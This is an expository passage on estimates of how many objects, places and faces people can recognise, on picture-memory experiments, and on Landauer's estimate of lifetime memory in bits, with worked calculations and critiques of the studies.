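Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014), in *SUN Database*, later applied a version of his method to places, which he had also left uncounted. From about 70,000 non-abstract words in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, they picked out the roughly 2,500 that could reasonably complete a sentence like "I am in a place". They merged synonyms and counted the inside and outside of a place separately if they look different, as with churches, which gave 908 kinds of place. The list excludes individual places such as the Grand Canyon but includes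 specialist terms such as "bullpen", so a given person may not know every kind on it.

Seven people, including two of the researchers, also recorded what kind of place they were in every half hour, for a total of 284 hours. They recorded 54 kinds, all of which were already on the list, which suggests that the list covers ordinary life well. But 54 is only 6 percent of the 908 kinds on the list, so a few days of observation reveal only a small part of what a person knows.

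Xiao and colleagues also estimated the number of object words. They checked a random 2 percent of the 70,000 words, about 1,400, and concluded that roughly 27,000 of the total named objects. This is close to Biederman's estimate of 30,000 but doesn't confirm it, because the 27,000 are dictionary words, including synonyms and the scientific names of species. Nobody tested whether any one person knew them. Biederman's estimate was also meant to include types of lamp that have no name of their own.

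For the same reason, the 30,000 can't simply be added to the 20,000 to 70,000 named concepts estimated from vocabulary. Both counts include the basic-level categories. Many of the types may be missing from the vocabulary count, but they add to it only if each is a separate concept and not just one of the shapes a person accepts as, for example, a lamp.

### The search for a direct count

In 2006 the computer-vision researcher Pietro Perona announced a talk titled *How Many Categories Can you Recognize?* He called Biederman's numbers the best available, but pointed out that they came indirectly, from counting words. He promised a method for estimating the number of categories directly, which would also show how often each one occurs.

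Perona does not seem to have published a total. The closest published work is Spain and Perona's *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, which used 97 photographs from Stephen Shore's visual diary of his travels in North America. Spain and Perona showed each photograph to 25 people, who each named ten objects in it. Together, the viewers named dozens of objects per photograph, but most objects appeared on only a few people's lists. Two people's lists for the same photograph typically shared only about two-thirds of their objects. Spain and Perona used the lists to study which objects viewers consider important, and Spain continued this work in *Modeling and Predicting Object Attention in Natural Scenes* (2011).

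Rare objects make a direct count difficult. Xiao and colleagues found that the frequency of an object category in their photographs was roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. If the most common category appears 10,000 times, the 10,000th most common appears about once. A researcher would therefore need an enormous number of photographs to find the rarest things people can recognise, and would still have to check who recognises them. In Xiao and colleagues' photographs, the 326,582 outlined and labelled objects fell into 5,650 categories. This is already more than Biederman's 3,000, although the labels include things like walls and sky, which he would not have counted.

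Undated course notes headed *1 Introduction* attribute another calculation to Perona, with about 1,000 names in each of 20 to 30 broad kinds of scene, for a total of 20,000 to 30,000. The notes give no data for either number, and the total would be too high if the same objects, such as chairs, appear in several kinds of scene.

In a later lecture, *VIsipedia*, Perona (2019) said that image-recognition systems should be ready for a much larger number of categories, in the tens of millions. He mentioned about 10,000 species of bird, 5 to 10 million kinds of animal and perhaps another 10 million man-made objects. The total covers things that someone might want a machine to identify, so it is not an estimate of what one person can recognise.

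### How computer vision adopted the 30,000

The estimate had its largest practical influence through ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition programs. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) describes the scale ImageNet's creators had in mind, citing one estimate that a typical child has seen about 3,000 distinct objects by age six and has learned enough from them to help distinguish 30,000 more categories.

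Both numbers match Biederman's, but their meaning has changed. Biederman got 3,000 by doubling a count of basic-level categories. He used the vocabulary of six-year-olds as one source for that count, and calculated how fast a child would have to learn to know 30,000 objects by that age. He did not report that children had seen 3,000 objects or could distinguish 30,000. Perona supervised Li's doctoral thesis, *Visual Recognition* (2005), and Biederman sat on her committee.

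ImageNet grew to 15 million pictures in 21,841 categories, including more than 800 kinds of bird. Its creators already had a scale of 30,000 in mind when they began, so its size is not independent support for that estimate. They also took the categories from WordNet, and few people could recognise all of them. Neuroscientists have since used the 30,000 figure to interpret recordings from neurons. Conclusions in at least two other fields now rely on this figure, which began as a rough allowance in a paper about geons.

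### How many faces people know

Biederman acknowledged that people can recognise thousands of faces, but left them out of his total. He suspected that people take longer to recognise a particular face than to see that it is a face, and that the brain has special mechanisms for faces. However, if a concept can represent a single individual, each familiar face belongs in the count.

In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) made what they believed was the first estimate of this number. They tested 25 students at two Scottish universities, with an average age of 24. Because nobody can list every face they know, they measured recall and recognition separately and combined the results.

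Each student first spent an hour listing people they knew personally. They went through each period of their lives in turn, using headings such as "neighbours" and "retail staff" as prompts. They could list someone whose name they did not know, for example as "school janitor", if the description identified one individual. But they had to be able to picture the face clearly or believe they would recognise it.

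The students listed an average of 362 people in the hour. By the end they were still adding names, but only about half as fast as at the start. The rate fell roughly in a straight line and would have reached zero after 145 minutes if the trend had continued. The total number of faces is the triangular area under this line, and the first hour covers 1 − (85/145)² ≈ 66 percent of it. The researchers therefore estimated that the students would have listed 549 people with unlimited time. This projection may be somewhat high, because ten other people who worked on such a list for five weeks in a pilot study listed an average of 429.

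In another session, the students listed famous people whose faces they knew and earned more money per face as their lists grew. They listed an average of 290 in an hour, from which the researchers projected a total of 395.

The recognition test used two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures. The students saw the first photograph of everyone in one session and the second in another, and said whether they recognised each face. They recognised about 1,145 faces in one set and 1,211 in the other, but the researchers counted only the 775 recognised in both. This rule removes most random errors, because a student who wrongly recognised one unfamiliar photograph in ten would wrongly recognise both photographs of only about one unfamiliar person in a hundred. It works less well for a stranger who looks like somebody the student knows.

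By comparing the two tests, the researchers found that for every famous face in the test that students had recalled, they could recognise 4.62. They then applied this ratio to all the faces:

| Step | Personally known | Famous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled in an hour | 362 | 290 | 652 |
| Projected for unlimited time | 549 | 395 | 944 |
| Multiplied by 4.62 | 2,536 | 1,825 | 4,361 |

The average they published is slightly lower, 4,240, perhaps because they did the calculation separately for each student. Individual estimates ranged from 1,031 to 8,579. Jenkins and colleagues rounded the average up to 5,000 and the range to between 1,000 and 10,000, since they were aiming only for the right order of magnitude. Counting a face when a student recognised either photograph would have raised the average to about 6,000 and the range to between 1,500 and 15,000.

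Applying the ratio to personally known faces is the least certain step, because the researchers tested recognition only with famous ones. If students had recalled everyone they knew personally, the total would be 549 + 1,825, or about 2,400. That is surely too low, since people often recognise a former classmate or shop assistant whom they would not have thought to list. But the true ratio for such faces could be lower or higher than 4.62, and more than half of the estimate depends on it. The students were also young, and an older adult has had more time to meet people and to forget them.

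Some of these faces belong to people whose names are already counted in the vocabulary-based range. A well-known actor may appear in both counts, while a fellow commuter whose name the person never learned appears only among the faces. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used for familiar places and objects. There seems to be no such estimate yet for the individual places and objects an adult can recognise, such as their own coat, a friend's kitchen or the street where they grew up.

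## Testing memory for thousands of pictures

Researchers cannot list every face or object a person has seen in life, but in picture-memory experiments they choose the pictures and know exactly how many each person has seen. In the largest such experiment, students looked at 10,000 photographs and later remembered an estimated two-thirds of them. These experiments measure how much people can learn over a few hours or days, not how much an adult has already stored.

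### Correcting for guesses

In the usual test, a person sees two pictures, one new and one shown earlier, and has to say which was shown earlier. Psychologists call this a forced choice because "don't know" is not an option. Someone who remembers nothing will still get about half the answers right by guessing.

To correct for this, suppose a person remembers a share m of the pictures and guesses at the rest, getting half of those right. The proportion of correct answers, p, is then

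p = m + (1 − m)/2, which gives m = 2p − 1.

A person who answers a fraction p of the test correctly after seeing N pictures remembers about N(2p − 1) of them. A score of 75 percent after 1,000 pictures means the person remembers about 500, not 750.

### From 612 pictures to 10,000

In one of the early large experiments, published in 1967, the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each and tested them immediately after. According to *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (Standing, 1973), they chose the right picture 98 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 588 pictures remembered. In similar tests they scored 90 percent for single words and 88 percent for short sentences.

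In *Perception and memory for pictures* (1970), Standing, Conezio and Haber showed people up to 2,560 photographs for five or ten seconds each. After an average delay of a day and a half, participants scored about 90 percent on a recognition test, which means they remembered roughly 2,050 pictures, allowing for guesses. Cutting the viewing time to one second or reversing the pictures' orientation in the test made little difference.

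Standing then varied the number of pictures to see how the number remembered grew. He collected 11,000 slides, which he likened to competent snapshots, and showed different numbers of them to groups of five students, for five seconds per slide. Most groups took the test two days later. The group with 10,000 pictures saw 2,000 a day for five days and took the test right after the last session, so their delay also averaged two days.

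| Pictures shown | Average errors | Correct | Estimated number remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 in 80 | 95.0% | 90 |
| 400 | 11.4 in 80 | 85.8% | 286 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 in 80 | 88.5% | 770 |
| 4,000 | 30.2 in 160 | 81.1% | 2,490 |
| 10,000 | 27.2 in 160 | 83.0% | 6,600 |

The scores don't fall smoothly, which is unsurprising with five people in each group. In the group that saw the most pictures, each error in the 160 trials lowered a student's estimate by 125 pictures. The standard deviation was 6.1 errors, so individual estimates typically differed from the average by several hundred pictures.

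Reviews sometimes give different figures for this experiment. Woodman and Polyn, for instance, describe three days of viewing and scores above 90 percent a week later. In the original paper, viewing took five days and the score was 83 percent after an average delay of two days.

The kind of material also affected how much people remembered. Students who saw 1,000 words remembered 615 of them. Those who saw 1,000 especially striking pictures, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth, remembered 880 after two days, and another group tested immediately remembered 992. One man, a gifted mathematician who reported almost no visual imagery, did far worse than everyone else and remembered only about 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures.

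All these numbers depend on the guessing correction, which treats each picture as either remembered or forgotten. Brady, Robinson and Williams (2024), in *Noisy and hierarchical visual memory across timescales*, argue that memories instead vary continuously in strength. If so, all 10,000 pictures may have left some trace, many of them faint, and the students chose whichever picture felt more familiar. The figure of 6,600 would then be the number of perfect memories needed to produce the same score.

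One of Standing's experiments bears on the simple correction for guessing, which assumes that people either remember a picture or guess. Four people saw pictures in sets of 100 and then had to find an old one among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 alternatives. If the assumption is right, the corrected estimate of how many pictures they remembered should be the same however many alternatives there are. It stayed between 87 and 97 out of 100, with no downward trend from 4 alternatives onward. This favours the simple correction, but people made too few errors for the result to rule out graded memories.

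Recall was much harder than recognition. After viewing 200 pictures, ten people had 40 minutes to describe as many as they could. They described about 52, using around six words for each, such as "Cliff with cliff dwellings". The recognition test that followed gave an estimate of 175 pictures remembered.

### Harder alternatives

A person can pass these tests without remembering much about each picture. Someone who remembers only that a picture showed a wedding can choose it over a picture of a beach. In *Human Memory Capacity for Object and Scene Representation*, Oliva (2008) quotes Standing recalling that he sorted the slides into themes such as cars, animals and plants, and used only a few visually distinct ones from each. The new picture in a pair would therefore usually have looked quite unlike the old one.

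Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, made the alternatives harder to tell apart. Fourteen adults spent five and a half hours looking at pictures of 2,500 objects on plain backgrounds, for three seconds each. The researchers told them to remember all the details and to press a key whenever a picture repeated, which kept them attentive. The participants noticed about 80 percent of the repeats even when more than 1,000 other pictures had come in between, and they rarely pressed the key by mistake.

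After a ten-minute break, they took a forced-choice test with three kinds of pairs:

- When the new picture showed a different kind of object, they scored 92.5 percent.
- When it showed another example of the same kind, they scored 87.6 percent.
- When it showed the same object in another state or pose, such as a door open instead of closed, they scored 87.2 percent.

Corrected for guessing, the scores correspond to about 2,125 objects remembered by kind, 1,880 remembered well enough to reject another example of the same kind, and 1,860 remembered well enough to reject the same object in another state. The participants did not know which pictures would be tested or what would appear beside them, so they could not have prepared by memorising only the detail that mattered.

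However, almost every object they saw was of a different kind. Someone who had to remember 2,500 chairs would presumably confuse them much more often. Standing mentions one earlier experiment in which people remembered pictures poorly, and its designers had deliberately made the pictures easy to confuse.

### From scores to bits

Brady and colleagues converted the scores to bits using a model that the psychologist Thomas Landauer published in 1986, in a paper best known for its estimate of a lifetime's memory. In the model, every picture has a random code of b bits, regardless of what it shows. The person stores the codes of the pictures they have seen. In the test, they work out the codes of both pictures and choose the one whose code is in memory.

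Mistakes happen only when the new picture has the same code as some picture in memory. Both pictures then seem familiar, and the person has to guess. The calculation has four steps:

1. With b bits there are C = 2ᵇ possible codes, so a new picture misses any one stored code with probability 1 − 1/C.
2. It misses the codes of all N stored pictures with probability (1 − 1/C)ᴺ.
3. The person is right every time it misses them and half the time it doesn't, so 2p − 1 = (1 − 1/C)ᴺ.
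4. Solving for the length of the code gives b = −log₂[1 − (2p − 1)^(1/N)].

For 2,500 pictures and a score of 92 percent, 2p − 1 is 0.84. The 2,500th root of 0.84 is about 0.99993026, which is less than 1 by 0.00006974, or about one in 14,340. The model therefore needs about 14,340 different codes, and log₂ 14,340 ≈ 13.8 bits. The unrounded score of 92.5 percent gives 13.9 bits.

Most of those bits come from the length of the list. The formula is very nearly log₂ N plus an amount that depends only on the score. For 2,500 pictures, log₂ N is 11.3 bits, and the score of 92 percent adds 2.5.

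*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* (Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues, 2017) applied the same formula to 48 children aged four and six. The children watched a series of pictures of everyday objects, each for three seconds, and clapped when one repeated. Nobody told them to remember the pictures. When they had to choose between a picture they had seen and one of a different kind of object, they were right 96.5 percent of the time on average. With 100 pictures in memory, the formula gives 10.43 bits per picture.

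Ferrara and colleagues found it striking that this was close to the adult figure. But the formula can't really compare the two groups, because the children saw so few pictures. For 100 pictures, log₂ N is only 6.6 bits, and the children's score adds 3.8. Nobody knows whether the children could have kept up the same score with 2,500 pictures, but if they had, the result would have been about 15.1 bits, more than for the adults.

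The same problem arises within Standing's data. The score of the group that saw 400 pictures implies a code length of 10.2 bits, or about 1,190 possible codes. If people's codes had that length, 10,000 pictures would have used nearly all of them, every new picture would have seemed familiar, and the group that saw 10,000 would have scored 50 percent. It scored 83 percent, which requires 14.6 bits. Brady and colleagues regard estimates of 10 to 14 bits from different experiments as comparable, but each extra bit doubles the number of codes, so the highest estimate implies 16 times as many codes as the lowest.

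A person could do just as well while storing fewer than 13.8 bits per picture. Instead of 2,500 separate codes, they could keep a checklist of all 14,340 possible codes and tick those that have come up. The checklist takes one bit per code, or less than six bits per picture seen, and gives exactly the same answers. Under this model, the smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of functional content.

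Brady and colleagues added four bits for detail. If a person stores two bits to distinguish one example from another, a similar object will match by chance a quarter of the time. The person must then guess, and half of those guesses are wrong, which gives an error rate of 12.5 percent, close to the measured rate. The other two bits explain the score for different states and bring the total to 17.8 bits per picture, or about 228,000 possible codes. Ferrara and colleagues added the same four bits to the children's figure and got 14.43 bits.

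This addition assumes that knowing which door it was doesn't help a person remember whether it was open. If the two kinds of information overlapped by half, the total would be 16.8 bits. *Real-World Objects Are Represented in Visual Long-Term Memory Both as Unbound Features* (2020) concludes that people can store objects either as separate features or as unified wholes, depending on the situation, so the overlap may vary.

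Asking more questions about each object would also raise the estimated number of bits. Brady and colleagues point out that a researcher could not simply ask a thousand questions and add up the results, because the answers would overlap. They say their estimate is not the true visual capacity of memory. The estimate does not depend on what the pictures show, so it would be the same for landscapes and coloured letters if people scored equally well on both.

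### Detail or gist

Before 2008, many psychologists thought that people who recognised thousands of pictures were relying on the gist of each picture. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* (2012) explains that a short verbal description could have been enough to reject the dissimilar alternatives in the early tests. There was also evidence that people miss large changes in what they see. In one experiment, two people carried a door between a pedestrian and a person asking for directions. Someone else took that person's place behind the door, and the pedestrian often failed to notice.

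The 2008 scores showed that people can retain more than the gist of a picture, but Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, questioned how much more. They compared the forced-choice test to a multiple-choice exam, in which a student who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan can pick Astana by ruling out Paris, London and Buenos Aires. Likewise, a person who is sure they haven't seen one picture can choose the other without remembering it well.

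They showed 28 people 910 objects and gave them two tests. One was the same forced choice as in 2008. In the other, people saw a single picture and judged whether it was old or new. The forced-choice scores were lower than in 2008, particularly when the alternatives were similar:

| New picture in the pair | Brady and colleagues: adults, 2,500 pictures | Cunningham and colleagues: adults, 910 pictures | Ferrara and colleagues: age 4, 100 pictures | Ferrara and colleagues: age 6, 100 pictures |
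|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different kind of object | 92.5% | 88% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Another example of the kind | 87.6% | 75% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Same object, another state | 87.2% | 73% | 86.3% | 87.8% |

In the single-picture test, people recognised only 60 percent of the old objects. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that scores fell much more in this test than in forced choice when the new pictures resembled the old ones. Compared with scores for new kinds of object, scores fell by 32 percent for other examples of the same kind (14 percent in forced choice) and by 38 percent for the same object in a different state (17 percent in forced choice). The researchers concluded that many of the memories were not detailed enough to support a judgement about a single picture.

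That comparison is misleading. The researchers had corrected the single-picture scores for people's tendency to answer "new", so somebody with no memory of the pictures would score zero. In forced choice, the same person would score 50 percent by guessing. Correcting for guessing changes the forced-choice scores of 88, 75 and 73 percent to 76, 50 and 46 percent. The second and third scores are then 34 and 39 percent lower than the first, almost the same falls as in the other test.

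The low figure of 60 percent isn't good evidence of poor memory either. People answered "old" to only 8 percent of the new kinds of object, so they were cautious about that answer, and cautious people reject some pictures that seem fairly familiar. Cunningham and colleagues calculated d′, a measure that separates memory from this caution. For new kinds of object, it was nearly the same in forced choice (1.66) as with single pictures (1.64).

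The two formats may still draw on memory in different ways. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases* (2017) reports an experiment in which the number of pictures affected forced-choice scores but not yes-or-no scores. The proposed explanation is that forced-choice scores depend more directly on what people have stored, while yes-or-no scores also depend on how well they can retrieve it. If so, a yes-or-no test, which shows a single picture, can miss details that are in memory.

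The stronger objection to the 2008 result is that when Cunningham and colleagues repeated the forced-choice test with fewer pictures, participants scored 75 percent instead of 88. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps the 14 people who viewed pictures for five and a half hours in 2008 were unusually motivated.

### Meaning and attention

People remember more detail when they understand what they are looking at. In *Massive visual long-term memory is largely dependent on meaning*, Shoval, Gronau and Makovski (2022) tested whether people remembered which way round a picture had been. People did poorly overall, and had practically no memory of the orientation of meaningless pictures. This fits the 1970 experiment, in which reversing the photographs hardly affected recognition, so people seem to have recognised the scenes without relying on their orientation.

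*Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* (2025) found that seeing hard-to-name objects still affected people's answers on a recognition test about three weeks later. It also made them more likely to call an object old when they should have called it new. Such familiarity is a kind of memory, but counting it as a remembered picture would probably overstate what people retained.

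The effort people make also matters, because in everyday life hardly anyone looks at objects for three seconds each to memorise their details. In *The lower bounds of massive memory*, Draschkow, Reinecke and colleagues asked people to look for distorted objects among normal ones and then gave them a surprise memory test. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017) tested people who had seen each object for half a second while paying attention to a word printed over it. People in both studies did better than chance, even with similar alternatives.

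However, people can score above chance while remembering very little. The most recent evidence suggests that casual viewing does reduce how much people remember. Dayan, Kreichman and Gilaie-Dotan (2026), in *During less engaging encoding conditions visual long-term memory is more limited*, tested 62 people with objects from the 2008 set. After 60 pictures, they scored 91 percent in forced choice when the alternative was dissimilar and 86 percent when it was similar. After 180 pictures, with six alternatives to choose from, they scored 55 percent when the alternatives were dissimilar and 41 percent when they were similar.

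Guessing among six pictures would be right 17 percent of the time. After correction for guessing, people remembered about 49 of 60 pictures and 83 of 180 when the alternatives were dissimilar, and 43 of 60 and 53 of 180 when they were similar. Tripling the number of pictures added only ten to the number that people could tell from similar ones. Some of the drop from the 2008 scores may come from the harder test, since a faint memory helps more against one alternative than against five. Even so, multiplying the 2008 scores by everything a person sees in a lifetime would greatly overestimate how much they remember. The entry on visual memory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats those scores as an upper bound on what careful viewing can achieve.

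### Why nobody has found the ceiling

In Standing's experiments, the number of pictures people remembered kept rising as they were shown more. It would have stopped rising if their memory for pictures had filled up. The number remembered followed a power law, growing roughly as the number shown to the power 0.93, so doubling the number shown raises the number remembered by about 90 percent. The proportion remembered therefore falls as people see more pictures.

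The students' endurance limited the experiment. At one picture every 5.6 seconds, 10,000 pictures take nearly 16 hours, not counting breaks. Standing tried the five-day programme himself and found it "extremely gruelling and unpleasant". He thought tiredness, rather than the load on memory, might explain some of the decline in scores.

He also extended the line for striking pictures to a million and estimated that 731,400 would be remembered, though no one in that part of the experiment had seen more than 1,000. Showing a million pictures at 2,000 a day would take 500 days, and his data cover only a few days of forgetting. The students who saw 10,000 pictures remembered those from the first day just as well as those from the last, but tiredness on the later days may have hidden some forgetting of the earlier pictures.

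Brady, Robinson and Williams note that many researchers have stopped looking for a fixed limit on long-term memory, because performance depends on how much the items interfere with one another and on what reminders people have. In *Image memorability depends on interference in memory* (2025), people found some images consistently easier to recognise and to tell apart from similar ones. A list of such images would give a higher estimate of memory capacity than a random list of the same length.

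### Why a remembered picture is not a concept

The students who remembered 6,600 photographs mostly gained memories of events (seeing each picture) rather than 6,600 new concepts. Someone who recognises a photograph of a dog with a pipe already had concepts of dogs and pipes, and used them to make sense of the picture.

A concept can represent one individual thing, but remembering a picture of a dog doesn't show that someone has a concept of that particular dog. The test only requires people to find one photograph of the dog more familiar than another picture, not to recognise the dog anywhere else. Jenkins and colleagues set a higher standard for faces by requiring students to recognise the same person in two different photographs.

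Remembered pictures can't be counted as one fact each, because a person may remember several facts about a picture, such as that the dog was brown and facing left, or have only a vague impression of having seen it before. A forced-choice score cannot distinguish between these cases, because the person never has to state anything about the picture.

The pictures used in the 2008 study are more informative about concepts than the scores are. For the main set, Brady and colleagues collected 2,600 pictures, each showing what they considered a different kind of object. That is well above the 1,500 common basic-level categories in Biederman's estimate. The researchers may have divided objects more finely than he did, and they did not ask participants to name them. But participants usually knew which object they had seen and could often say which details they had recognized it by, so they probably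 understood what most of the objects were.

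## Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memory in bits

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer estimated that an adult retains about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, of information from experience. The random-code model that Brady and colleagues used for pictures comes from the same paper.

Landauer estimated the information in a lifetime's memory in three ways. He multiplied the rate at which people take in information by the length of a life, then repeated the calculation with an allowance for forgetting. He also worked out how much information adults need for things they can do, such as understanding words. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that all his estimates were of the same order of magnitude. Merkle thought the result was probably right only to within a factor of ten, but quoted Landauer's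 view that this is enough to think about questions such as how much a robot would need to know to match a person.

### Two bits per second

Landauer treated memory as a telephone line carrying information from the past to the future, to compare what goes in with what comes out. He analysed experiments, some his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took sensitive tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice.

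Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to find out how much anyone could guess. Suppose a word is missing from a sentence, and people who have not read the passage can narrow it down to eight equally likely words, which leaves three bits of uncertainty. People who have read it can narrow the word down to two equally likely options, which leaves one bit. The readers have retained two bits about the word, although they can't say for certain what it was.

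Landauer took the amount people retained and divided it by the time they had spent on the material. According to Merkle, the result was very nearly two bits per second for every kind of material.

From the early picture experiments, Landauer estimated that people stored 10 to 14 bits per picture. They typically looked at each picture for five or six seconds, which gives a rate of 1.7 to 2.8 bits per second. But the rate depends heavily on the assumed code, because people could pass the test with fewer bits than a random code uses. They need at least log₂(1/f) bits per picture, where f is the chance that a new picture seems familiar. In Shepard's experiment f was 4 percent, so 4.6 bits would have been enough, compared with 13.9 for a random code.

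The table applies both codes to the experiments with the most pictures, including the one in which Standing showed people 10,000.

| Experiment | Pictures | Seconds per picture | Bits per second, random code | Bits per second, shortest code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard | 612 | 6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Standing, Conezio and Haber | 2,560 | 5 or 10 | 2.7 or 1.3 | 0.5 or 0.2 |
| Standing | 10,000 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
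| Brady and colleagues | 2,500 | 3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The rate for Brady and colleagues' study is high partly because it leaves out the time between pictures. Over the full five and a half hours, the rate falls to 1.8 bits per second with a random code.

Nobody knows which code the brain uses, and it probably isn't the shortest possible one for the material in a psychologist's test. *One Minute Every Moment*, an essay on working memory, gives the example that seven digits contain about 23 bits and seven letters about 33, but a person who can hold either string in mind may be using the same amount of memory for both. So two bits per second is reasonable for a rough estimate, but the true rate could easily be several times lower.

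### From seconds to a lifetime

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 21 million waking seconds a year, or 1.47 billion in 70 years. At two bits per second, that person would take in

2 × 1.47 billion ≈ 2.9 billion bits,

or about 370 megabytes. Merkle gives the total as somewhat over 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

This sum assumes that people never forget what they still remember when tested at most a few days later. Landauer therefore also estimated how much people forget, using picture recognition and the dates of events in people's lives.

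Shepard's participants chose the right picture 98 percent of the time immediately after seeing the pictures and 90 percent a week later. These scores correspond to a drop from 13.9 to 11.4 bits per picture with a random code, a loss of 18 percent, and from 4.6 to 2.3 bits with the shortest code, a loss of half. The choice of code therefore affects the estimate of forgetting as well as that of learning.

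The dates of remembered events allow a check on forgetting over longer periods. In *On the retention function for autobiographical memory* (1982), students wrote down events from their lives and then dated them. If people store equally many events from each day, the drop in events reported from earlier periods shows how much they have forgotten. This method may overstate the loss, because people can fail to think of an event that they would remember with a reminder.

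The remembered date also becomes less precise. *Telescoping is not time compression* reports that psychologists' errors in dating past colloquia over a two-year period grew by 0.4 days for each day elapsed. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person can place an event from 10 days ago to within 4 days either way. That narrows two years to 8 days, which takes log₂(730/8) ≈ 6.5 bits. For an event from 320 days ago, the error is 128 days either way, and the date carries only 1.5 bits. One bit is lost each time the event's age doubles, so the loss is fast at first and then very slow.

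To see how much forgetting matters over a lifetime, suppose a person takes in *a* bits a year and loses a constant share *k* of everything stored each year. After *T* years, the amount left is

M = (a/k)(1 − e^(−kT)).

The totals for a 70-year-old who learns at a steady rate for 16 hours a day are as follows:

| Bits per second | No loss | 3% lost a year | 10% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.1 billion |
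| 1 | 1.5 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.2 billion |
| 2 | 2.9 billion | 1.2 billion | 0.4 billion |
| 5 | 7.4 billion | 3.1 billion | 1.1 billion |

A person who stores two bits per second and loses 3 percent of the total each year would accumulate 1.2 billion bits over a lifetime, close to Landauer's estimate. They would already have about half of that at age 20, because losses grow with the amount stored. The 3 percent is only an example, and a constant yearly rate describes forgetting poorly.

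The number of hours may be the weakest assumption. People in memory experiments pay attention to material that is mostly new to them, whereas much of a normal day resembles the day before. A commuter learns little from the five-hundredth trip on the same road. Casual viewing also leaves weaker memories than deliberate study, as Dayan and colleagues found with pictures. If a person learns at the laboratory rate for only 4 of their 16 waking hours, every total in the table falls to a quarter of its value. The range then runs from about 26 million to 7.4 billion bits, a factor of 280.

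### Working back from what adults can do

Landauer's remaining approach starts from what adults know now, so it avoids assumptions about hours and forgetting. In one study, he used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew. He then calculated that storing the sound of a word takes about 30 to 50 bits.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is about that size. An average English word has about 7.5 phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. Identifying each phoneme from a set of 50 takes 5.6 bits, so the whole word takes 42 bits. Fewer bits are actually needed, because English allows only some sequences of sounds.

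Word forms account for very little of Landauer's billion bits. At 30 to 50 bits each, the 42,000 lemmas that a median American 20-year-old recognises take 1.3 to 2.1 million bits. Even Hartmann's 215,000 words would need at most 10.8 million, or about 1 percent of that total. By Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, everything an adult has learned about their language, including what the words mean, takes only 12.5 million bits.

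The rest would have to be other knowledge, such as facts, faces, places, tunes and personal memories. To reach 10⁹ bits, a person who knows 42,000 words would need about 24,000 bits of knowledge per word. That is nearly nine times the 2,750 bits in the earlier example of sixty facts about one dog, and people usually know less about an ordinary object, such as a colander, than about their own dog. Vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that a person stores a billion bits, though the total could still be that high.

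### What people remember and what they could hold

Hunter responded to Landauer in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). As the title indicates, the 10⁹ bits were an estimate of what people had retained, not of what their minds were capable of.

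People who cite the estimate often overlook this distinction between functional content and hardware capacity. Merkle called it the "functional capacity" of memory and concluded that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than was available in 1988. That doesn't follow from Landauer's figure, because a machine might store knowledge less compactly than his calculation assumes and would also need room for anything his tests missed.

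### What the tests miss

Landauer's experiments covered things people had read, seen or heard. They left out skills such as riding a bicycle and would also miss much other implicit memory, such as knowing how close to stand to a stranger.

Some memories show up only when a person learns the same thing again. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of one co-author, Richard Atkinson. In 1954 he memorised lists of adjectives in a fixed order for his doctoral research. Sixty-seven years later, he learned two lists of those adjectives, with half of each list in the original order and half scrambled. Over 15 rounds, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He did not notice that the words came from his dissertation.

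The researchers suspect that a recognition test would have found nothing. They also call the result anecdotal, because it comes from one person and could be due to chance.

Their other case is a visual search skill. In 1998 and 1999, Denis Cousineau spent 74 hour-long sessions searching displays for certain unfamiliar shapes. When he tried again 22 years later, his average speed was about the same as in the 12th session, and adding more shapes to the display slowed him down hardly more than at the end of his training. He had to learn the search again for new shapes of the same type, so he had retained something specific to the old ones. He had occasionally seen the old shapes while preparing publications, but had not practised the search.

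Maxcey and colleagues take both cases as mild support for the idea that people often fail to retrieve memories they still have. If so, an estimate that subtracts everything people fail to recall or recognise subtracts too much. Neither case provides a figure in bits, so it is hard to say how much this would change the total.

### A ceiling from ten bits per second

A newer estimate sets an upper limit on what a person could learn in a lifetime. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of how fast people perceive, decide and act, and concluded that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

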